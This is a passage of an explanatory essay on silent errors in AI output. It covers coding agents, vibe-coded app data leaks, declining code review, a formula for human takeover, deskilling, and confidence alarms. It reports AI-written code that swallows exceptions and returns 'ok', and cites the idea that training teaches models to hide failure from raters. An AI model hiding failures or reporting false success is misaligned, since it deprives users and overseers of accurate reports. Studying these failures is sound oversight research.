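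More thorough tests would not solve the whole problem. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code and its tests exercised every listed requirement and passed, but its code failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread requirement explained 54 per cent of these cases. The first author examined a sample of 60 and found that the requirements explicitly stated the correct behaviour in 34. Like the tests for the working-days function, the agents' tests covered the right behaviour but expected the wrong result.

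### Repeated attempts and second models

A developer might hope to expose a misreading by running the agent again, or trying another model, and comparing the answers. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 real bugs from five Python projects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are all older than the models in FeatureArc. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 attempts, but only 44 per cent of the fixes passed the project's tests.

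On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted five fixes and all five were wrong. The same happened to Llama on 33 bugs, Claude on 7 and Gemini on 4. Mehta calls these silent semantic failures because anyone who checks only whether the agent finishes its task will miss them. The projects' tests caught every one. But the decisive tests in this kind of benchmark come from the developers who fixed the bug, so a company with a new bug does not have them yet.

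One of the bugs was in Astropy, a library for astronomers, which silently converted a certain kind of data. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a four-line change. Claude misread the bug report as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning, and all five of its attempts failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake and also failed five times.

Mehta argues that agents produce nearly the same wrong fix each time. On a scale of textual overlap, GPT-5's wrong fixes for the same bug scored 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. This comparison exaggerates the point, because any two attempts at one bug are likely to change the same lines. GPT-5's fixes averaged 0.29 across all bugs, on what seems to be the same scale, so the consistently wrong ones were no more alike than usual. The pass and fail results are better evidence, because for almost every bug either all five attempts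 passed or none did. A developer who saw five similar answers therefore could not conclude that they were right.

A second model's errors are also only partly independent of the first's. The published overlap between GPT-5 and Llama implies that 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were on bugs where Llama also failed silently, compared with about 12 or 13 expected by chance. All four models failed on eight of the bugs in every attempt. On such bugs, two models may agree on a wrong answer.

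Mehta also told GPT-5 to write a failing test before changing any code, a standard practice among programmers. Its success rate was 44.0 per cent with this instruction and 44.4 per cent without it, while the number of bugs with silent failures fell from 19 to 16. The instruction helped in some projects and hurt in others, partly because writing the test used up effort on hard bugs. A test also cannot correct an agent's misreading if the agent bases the test on it.

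### Programs that hide their own errors

Most programming languages have a built-in alarm called an exception. When an operation fails, such as saving a record to a database, the exception stops the program unless some part of the code catches it. Catching it is often right because the program can then retry the operation or show the user an error. But the code can also catch the exception and continue as if the operation had succeeded, so a monitoring system doesn't count the failure.

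In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) gives the example of a function that fails to save some data, writes a line in a log and returns the status "ok". The rest of the program then proceeds as though the data had been saved. Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously would require the function to stop or report the failure.

To see whether AI-written code does this more often, Parris built a scanner for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people, matched by language and size. The scanner found 0.435 high-severity problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. The AI rate was higher in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The difference was concentrated in exception handling, where the AI files had 263 failures and the human files 185. Several other checks found similar numbers in both groups, and the human files had more failures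 in supervising background tasks, 96 to 80.

This is reasonable evidence of a difference in the files studied, but its cause is less certain. The matching did not account for project type, and a web shop may handle failures differently from a scientific library. Some of the flagged code may also be intentional, since a program can sensibly continue when an unimportant step fails. Parris devised both the theory and the scanner, so an independent replication would be more valuable.

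The theory is that models learn to hide failure from human feedback during training. People who rate code may penalize a crash more heavily than a program that runs and returns a poor result, so a model learns to avoid crashes. This fits with raters of ordinary text preferring confident answers, but none of Parris's comparisons tests the theory. Parris proposes testing it in future work by comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback.

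### Security holes behind working features

Most tests check that a program does what a legitimate user wants. Security depends on preventing misuse by anyone else, and a developer who has not thought of an attack will not write a test for it. A program can therefore meet every functional requirement and still let strangers read its data.

For *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks to collect examples of silent failure. Of 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the functional checks but were flagged as dangerous by a scanner or a risk score. The researchers read the code and confirmed 170 of these as silent failures.

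| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection | 82 |
| The agent introduced a new weakness | 52 |
| The agent added a protection that an attacker could get round | 36 |

In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which lets an attacker insert commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. Inadequate protections like this one had the highest average risk score of the three groups. They may also be the hardest for a reviewer to catch, because the code visibly contains a defence.

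The 170 cases do not show how often current agents fail this way, because all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures. The shared model may also explain why 107 of the cases came from tasks on which at least three systems left the same weakness. The cases exclude any weaknesses that both the scanner and the risk score missed. But the scanner and score detected all 170, so only the functional tests missed these failures. A security scan would have raised an alarm, along with 82 other warnings that the researchers rejected.

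### Lovable

Lovable is a Swedish company whose service builds websites and apps from descriptions in ordinary language, so its customers need no technical training. The 170 Lovable apps mentioned earlier shared a fault in the database behind the app, not a faulty login check. The faulty login check was part of a separate incident the following year.

An app's database needs rules that decide which records each visitor may read, known as row-level security. Without them, the database will return everyone's orders to anyone who queries it directly, even if the app's page shows each customer only her own. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes finding this flaw in March 2025 on one Lovable site, where changing a single request returned the whole table of users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase and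 tried the same thing. It worked on 170. Semafor reported that the exposed data included names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for paid AI services.

The owners had no reason to doubt their apps, because every page worked and each customer saw the right records. The fault appeared only when someone tried to read data they should not have had access to. A professional could easily write a test for this, but most of Lovable's customers did not know they needed one. The number of faulty apps may have been higher, since the script checked only home pages and did not log in.

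Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked whether an app had any row-level rule but not whether the rule was right, so an app whose rule let everyone in would have passed. In May Palmer could still add a record to the first site and mark it as paid without paying. He worked for Replit, a competitor, but the flaw has an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, as reproduced by Aqua Security (2025), Lovable disputes it on the grounds that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data.

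The faulty login check became public in February 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in one education app that Lovable had featured in its showcase. The worst was the login check, which blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access. The app exposed 18,697 user records. Lovable replied that the app included code it had not generated, according to *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026).

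An inverted check should have been easier to notice than a missing database rule, because it turns away legitimate users. One test with a logged-in user would have exposed it, and a complaint might have too. Yet the app had more than 100,000 views on the showcase by the time Khan reported the problem, and Lovable's support staff closed his ticket without replying.

Similar exposures have continued on a larger scale. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools of this kind. Many were presumably meant to be public, but about 5,000 contained sensitive company data.

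### How often people review AI-written code

In professional teams, a developer usually submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the program. The colleague can comment on the change, ask for corrections or approve it. This review can catch a misread requirement that every automatic check has missed, if the colleague understands the requirement and reads the code.

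*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. The rate was about 80 per cent for pull requests with no trace of AI and typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", people who direct many agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. This group was therefore already getting less review than others before such agents were in use.

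When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review and the people involved often steered the agent instead of examining the code independently.

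Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described difficulty keeping up with the volume, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty. Some companies have deliberately given up human review. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

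These records don't show whether an author read an agent's code carefully, or at all, before submitting it, though that reading is an important check. A formal approval is also weak evidence that the reviewer read the code, since a reviewer can click "approve" without opening the change.

### When output doubles and reverts do not

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of review under pressure. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer using AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

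The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, because the total had tripled. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share of the total went from 11 to 32 per cent. After allowing for author, month and size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9 per cent more comments.

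Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers would have had to revert more changes if AI had filled the program with errors that visibly broke it, so the result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It deserves some weight because the company had strong reasons to keep its product working and the study covered many months of heavy AI use.

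However, a change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Suppose 4 per cent of changes contain a serious error and developers find and revert half of them, so that reverts equal 2 per cent of changes. If the error rate rises to 6 per cent and developers find only a third, reverts still equal 2 per cent, but the share of changes with an undetected error doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. With three times as many changes, the number of such errors rises sixfold. The study does not show that this happened, but a fall in human review could lower the share of errors found.

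Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown about 2.6-fold by April 2026, while all pull requests had grown 1.8-fold. That could mean more new errors, or that AI helped developers clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features in the same part of the code base, but they call this link coarse.

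The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and note that reverts miss defects and incidents. For errors that break something, quality probably did remain stable. The revert rate is nearly uninformative about errors like the one in the working-days function, because the program keeps running and the tenants whose replies it rejects may never learn that the count was wrong. Finding out whether quality held would take records of customer incidents or a close reading of a random sample of the unreviewed changes.

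## What the ability to take over is worth

In medicine, law and software, reviewers and tests catch only some of the errors AI systems make. Being able to do the work by hand helps only with the errors someone catches. It can also do harm if a person doubts a correct result and replaces it with a wrong one. The net effect depends on four numbers.

### The formula

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the AI system's results that are wrong |
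| *d* | Detection rate, the share of wrong results that the reviewer flags |
| *f* | False alarm rate, the share of correct results that the reviewer flags |
| *r* | Chance that the person gets the right answer when redoing the work by hand |

Assume that the person redoes every flagged result and uses the new version. A final result can then be wrong in three ways. The reviewer may have missed a wrong AI result, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *d*) of all cases. The reviewer may have flagged a wrong result, but the person's own version was wrong too, a share *pd*(1 − *r*). Or the reviewer flagged a correct result and the person replaced it with a wrong one, a share (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *r*). The two shares that start from a wrong AI result add up to *p*(1 − *dr*), so the share of results that are wrong at the end is

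*p*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *r*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are wrong, and a reviewer flags 20 per cent of the wrong results and none of the correct ones. The reviewer redoes the 10 flagged results by hand, with a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, and so corrects 9 on average. The other 40 errors go unnoticed and one flagged result is still wrong, so 41 errors remain.

| Case, per 1,000 results with 50 errors | *d* | *f* | *r* | Errors at the end |
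|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 0 | 90% | 41 |
| Perfect manual skill | 20% | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Much better detection | 80% | 0 | 90% | 14 |
| Some false alarms, weaker manual skill | 20% | 5% | 80% | 51.5 |

Perfect manual skill removes only one more error than in the starting example, because the person never notices 40 of the errors. Raising the detection rate to 80 per cent leaves 14 errors, of which 10 go unnoticed and 4 remain after the person redoes the work.

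### When takeover adds errors

In the last row of the table, takeover slightly increases the number of errors. The reviewer flags 10 of the 50 wrong results, and the person corrects 8. But the reviewer also flags 5 per cent of the 950 correct results, or 47.5 on average, and the person gets a fifth of those wrong. That adds 9.5 errors, more than the 8 corrected.

Takeover reduces errors only if *r* is greater than the share of flags that are false:

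*r* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A false flag marks a result the AI system got right, so the share of flags that are false is the AI system's accuracy on the flagged results. Taking over reduces errors only if the person is more accurate than the AI system on those results. In the example, 47.5 of the 57.5 flags are false, or 83 per cent, so a person who is right 80 per cent of the time is not quite accurate enough. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time would bring the errors down to about 46.

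A more suspicious reviewer usually detects more errors but also raises more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates staff working without their usual automatic checker. They detect 50 per cent of errors at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 79 per cent at a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. With 50 errors in 1,000 results, accepting the higher false alarm rate raises the final number of errors from about 40 to 56 if *r* is 80 per cent, but lowers it from about 29 to 22 if *r* is 95 per cent. Manual skill is therefore worth more than the starting example suggests, because a skilled person can reduce errors by acting on weaker doubts.

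### What the formula assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that *r* is the same for easy and hard cases. Using a single average can make takeover look better than it is. In the CORA study, physicians working alone scored 73 per cent on the questions CORA got right and 52 per cent on those it got wrong. If these two figures replace the single *r*, and the detection rate is 20 per cent and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, takeover corrects about 5 errors and adds about 13.

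The formula also assumes that a person who flags a result redoes it, but the Delaware lawyer filed only a superficial correction. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, though a reviewer who catches only the dangerous ones may be doing an excellent job. It also leaves out the time spent redoing results. In the example with false alarms, the person redoes 57 or 58 results to correct 8.

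To use the formula, an organisation has to measure *r* in unaided work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that participants' results with AI help systematically overstated how well they did alone afterwards. A firm that judges its staff by their AI-assisted output may likewise overestimate what they could do in a takeover.

### The view that fallback is worthless without a trigger

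If nobody ever flags anything, *d* and *f* are both zero and *r* drops out of the formula, so the 50 errors remain whether the person is an expert or a beginner. On this view, money spent on keeping up manual skills is wasted until people have a way to know when to use them.

The arithmetic is right, and it also implies that when detection is poor but not absent, takeover can't remove a larger share of the errors than the reviewer detects. But competent readers usually detect some errors, even without an alarm. The position also treats the trigger and the skill as separate, which is reasonable for a tank with a siren but much less so for a memo, where the reader's own knowledge of the law may be the only trigger.

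### The view that skill is itself the detector

If people use the same knowledge to notice an error and to repair it, *d* rises and falls with *r*, so losing skill lowers both. Suppose a reviewer's manual skill halves, from 90 to 45 per cent, and the detection rate also halves, from 20 to 10 per cent. The number of errors corrected per 1,000 results then drops from 9 to about 2, a loss of three-quarters.

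Some evidence supports the link. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares dermatology professionals with non-experts who judged art. Both groups got about 51 per cent of the relevant cases right before seeing misleading AI advice. Afterwards, the professionals got 44 per cent right and the non-experts 34 per cent.

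That comparison spans two different tasks, and it may reflect stubbornness more than skill at detecting errors, because people who rarely change their minds will resist bad advice even when they notice nothing wrong with it. When the professionals started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the non-experts. But when they started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the non-experts.

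*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. It reanalyses ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In the five where the same people worked with and without AI, those who did better alone also did considerably better with AI advice. But high and low performers did not differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong.

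Together, these results suggest that skilled people catch more AI errors mainly because they more often have the right answer in mind and notice when the AI's answer differs. They do not seem to have a special sense for bad advice. This matters for AI drafts because a lawyer can read an entire memo without forming an independent view of the question.

Skill is also specific to a field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that even experts rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Such a person may be as confident as an expert but detect errors no more often than a beginner.

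### Whether using AI wears skill away

If skill helps people notice errors, it matters whether working with AI reduces that skill. Colonoscopy is a useful case because detection is most of the task. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. If the AI misses a polyp, the doctor gets no warning and has to notice it without help.

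Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to Sánchez, they compared procedures done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Because the study was not randomised, differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the fall. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

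A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
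| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before AI. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. Some inexperienced doctors performed few procedures (three did 25 or fewer in the last phase), and this group was also gaining ordinary experience throughout.

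In the Polish study, doctors were using AI in some procedures and working without it in others during the same months, while the doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the system is removed. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on. A habit of looking around less would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. However, the Polish study is more relevant to silent failures, because an AI system misses polyps while doctors are using it. Neither study measured how many of the AI system's misses the doctors caught.

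Gan and Gan summarise evidence from aviation which suggests that some skills last longer than others. In simulators, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. If the same is true in offices, a law partner's thirty years of experience may be a poor guide to how well they would now draft a brief unaided, and the judgement needed to notice a fault may fade before more mechanical skills do.

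### People who never did the work by hand

Experienced doctors and pilots already had their skills when they began relying on automation. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators now applies to junior lawyers, doctors and programmers.

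In the clearest experiment, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the company behind the research. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

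The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and are the part of the quiz most similar to catching an AI system's errors. The developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them what such errors look like. However, the comparison between question types was exploratory, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. It tested what people had learned about one library in about half an hour and didn't measure whether they would later notice a faulty program at work.

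How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they interacted with the assistant.

| Pattern of AI use | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
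| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so more capable developers may have asked better questions. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews larger studies that show a similar pattern. In trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial with 211 participants, access to an assistant instead raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Much of the gain came from participants who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains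 once they no longer had access to it.

Training with AI can also work in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI detection had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than trainees who had not. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence. Still, marking a polyp on the screen shows trainees what to look for and leaves them to examine and remove it, while an assistant that supplies a finished program leaves much less for the learner to do.

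A junior who has never done the work by hand can call in a senior who has. In the formula, *d* would then be the junior's rate and *r* the senior's. If the junior detects 5 per cent of the 50 errors and has a 40 per cent chance of correcting each one, the junior corrects one. Passing the detected errors to a senior with an *r* of 90 per cent corrects about two. The gain is small because the senior sees only the work the junior doubts. Bainbridge added that the supervisor, too, will be unable to take over without having kept up the relevant knowledge and skills.

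### The view that late triggers still call on the skill

Many errors that a reviewer misses come to light eventually, when a treatment fails, a customer complains, or an opposing lawyer looks up a case. Someone then has to redo the work, so manual skill has a value that the starting example leaves out. If later events expose 12 of the 40 errors that the reviewer missed, a person with an *r* of 90 per cent corrects about 11 of them. This raises the number of errors corrected through manual skill from 9 to about 20.

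Late triggers also tend to be more reliable than doubts. An opponent who reports that a case does not exist is usually right. If only one late trigger in ten is false, anyone who gets the work right more than 10 per cent of the time will reduce errors by redoing it. Late repair reduces the number of wrong results that remain, but not necessarily the number that cause harm, because the damage may already be done. A new diagnosis does not undo months of the wrong treatment, and repairing a database does not recover the records that strangers have copied.

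Taking over also requires staff to have the skill when the trigger comes. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff work alongside an automatic checker that is occasionally unavailable. In their model, human expertise improves error detection even while the checker works, but by less when the checker is better. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors therefore pays for less practice as its checker improves.

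| Automatic checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with invented costs, so only the direction of the effect is informative. The organisation with the better checker makes fewer errors overall, so it has not been careless. Its staff regain most of the ability they lost through practice and training, but only after the failure, which is too late for the first decisions.

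In Gan and Gan's model, if staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation that needs a capability of 1 throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. A plan to retrain people once a problem appears does not cover the shortfall before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. If it fails silently, staff do not start rebuilding their capability, and the shortfall lasts longer.

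### The view that takeover adds errors when the AI is better

A person can improve the outcome by taking over from an AI system that is right more often than they are. Under the formula, the person has to be more accurate than the system only on the results that someone has flagged, which should contain a higher proportion of errors than the rest. In the example with false alarms, the AI system is right 95 per cent of the time overall but 83 per cent of the time on flagged results. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time therefore improves the outcome by taking over the flagged results.

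The objection becomes stronger as AI systems improve. With a detection rate of 20 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the manual skill needed to break even rises steeply.

| Share of AI results that are wrong | Share of flags that are false, which *r* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 96% |

A reviewer whose doubts were useful with an older system may therefore do harm with a newer one, even if they are no worse at the job.

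Berger and colleagues' data show that this is a practical problem. The AI systems were right in 77 per cent of cases, and people disagreed with them in about a third. People disagreed with a correct AI answer in 21 per cent of all cases and with a wrong one in 13 per cent. If each disagreement counts as a flag, about 62 per cent of the flags were false. The questions were yes-or-no, so the person was right in only the other 38 per cent. Had people always insisted on their own answer, errors per 100 cases would have risen from the AI's 23 to about 31.

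People adopted the AI's answer in 34 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. These averages imply about 26 or 27 errors per 100 cases, fewer than if people had never adopted the AI's answer but more than if they had always done so. The results varied across the ten datasets, and in some of them people with AI advice did better than the AI alone.

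The value of being able to take over also varies between people. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a debugging experiment in which novice programmers did much better with a language model, while experienced ones did somewhat better without it. The models are now old, so the level of experience at which people do better alone has probably changed, but a firm would still need to know who is taking over to judge whether takeover helps.

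Yes-or-no questions are simpler than most professional work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on a task closer to that work. It used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, each calling for a full plan of tests, drugs, advice and follow-up. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the AI system, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of the plans could have caused severe harm if a doctor had followed them as written. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which are especially likely to be silent.

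The 2026 version of the study includes a randomised experiment with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary reference sources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher if they included more of the appropriate actions and fewer of the inappropriate ones, with extra weight for serious harm. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone.

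Replacing one of those models' plans with a physician's own would therefore have lowered the score on average. The experiment does not test takeover directly, because the physicians did not flag faulty AI plans and redo them. The scoring may also explain some of their deficit. The list of possible actions started from suggestions by eight language models, so a good idea that none of them had suggested earned nothing. The automatic grader also counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it without stating it, which penalises brief writers. Wu and colleagues checked the grader against physicians' judgements and found close agreement, but physicians may not think every piece of routine advice belongs in a written plan.

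In the transcripts, the physicians left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested and included appropriate actions that it had missed. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. When work consists of many separate decisions, it is therefore better to take over by correcting parts of the result than by replacing all of it. A physician who notices that a plan lacks an urgent test can add the test and keep the rest, and needs to be right only about the test. The same approach failed in the Delaware brief, where one false account of a case was a good reason to distrust the others. A missing test is much weaker evidence that the drugs on the list are wrong.

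## Adding alarms to AI output

In the earlier example, better detection removed far more errors than perfect manual skill did. Few reviewers will reach a detection rate of 80 per cent by reading more carefully, so researchers are trying to add alarms to AI output. Their methods range from asking a model for a confidence estimate to having a computer check every step of a proof.

### False alarms when errors are rare

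Suppose an alarm catches 80 per cent of wrong results and also flags 10 per cent of correct ones. Its usefulness depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

| Per 1,000 results | 5% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 70% | 93% |
| Errors with no alarm | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a result with no alarm is wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% |

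If checking a flagged result takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends about 34 minutes for each error found at the higher error rate and 134 minutes at the lower one. A false alarm flags a correct result, so redoing the flagged results by hand improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the share of alarms that are false. For at least half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate can be at most *pd*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate and *d* the detection rate. At a 1 per cent error rate that limit is about 0.8 per cent, so the false alarm rate has to fall sharply as the AI system improves.

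Researchers who study warnings separate compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing while it stays silent. False alarms reduce compliance over time. This is not unreasonable, since a clinician who dismissed every alert from the Epic Sepsis Model would have been right almost nine times in ten. Acting on false alarms can also do harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

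Reliance becomes a problem when people take an alarm's silence as proof that nothing is wrong, as the students with an automated aid in Skitka's flight simulator seem to have done. Suppose a reader would catch 10 of 50 errors alone, and a weak alarm catches 15 per cent of the 50, as the coding agents' own final tests did with their errors. If the reader stays just as careful and the two miss errors independently, together they catch 16. If the reader stops looking whenever the alarm is silent, the total falls to 7 or 8, fewer than the reader would catch alone.

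### The model's stated confidence

The simplest alarm has the model report its confidence in each answer and flags any answer below a limit, say 80 per cent. That confidence should be calibrated, which means that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. But even calibrated confidence may not show which answers to check. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 95 per cent confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

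A score called AUROC measures how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested four fairly small models on trivia and science questions, asking each whether its own answer was true. The probability that the model gave to "true" scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on errors that changed when the researchers repeated the question, but between 0.53 and 0.75 on errors that the model repeated every time. Larger, newer models may do better, but a model's confidence is likely to be least helpful for detecting the mistakes it makes consistently.

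A confidence signal also has to change what the reader does. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling users how well an AI system performs. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the most common method, did not improve their decisions. Showing its record on similar earlier cases did improve them, especially when the system was wrong but confident.

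This makes sense because overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help a doctor decide which one to doubt. The system's record on similar cases varies from case to case, and it draws on information from outside the model because someone has checked which earlier answers were right. Such a record is therefore easier to provide for skin lesions with biopsy results than for legal arguments that no court has ruled on. The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Wang suggests that people learn when to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation.

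Colours are a quicker way to show confidence. In a randomised trial in 2026, Qazi and colleagues assigned 72 physicians to work with or without a nudge that included colour-coded confidence signals. The main safety concern with such a nudge is a wrong diagnosis that carries a reassuring colour, and an average can hide these cases. Suppose an AI system gets 10 diagnoses wrong, and the signal marks 8 red and 2 green. Physicians who would have caught 4 of the 10 without colours might now catch 7 of the red ones and neither of the green ones. They would catch more errors overall, but the two marked green would be harder to catch than before.

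### Disagreement between repeated answers

A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. If the content changes between attempts, the answer is probably a guess. A change in wording alone is a poor sign of guessing. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which are worded differently but name the same capital of France.

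Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it as a general way to detect errors on questions to which people may not know the answer. A program first puts the same question to the model several times. A second program compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

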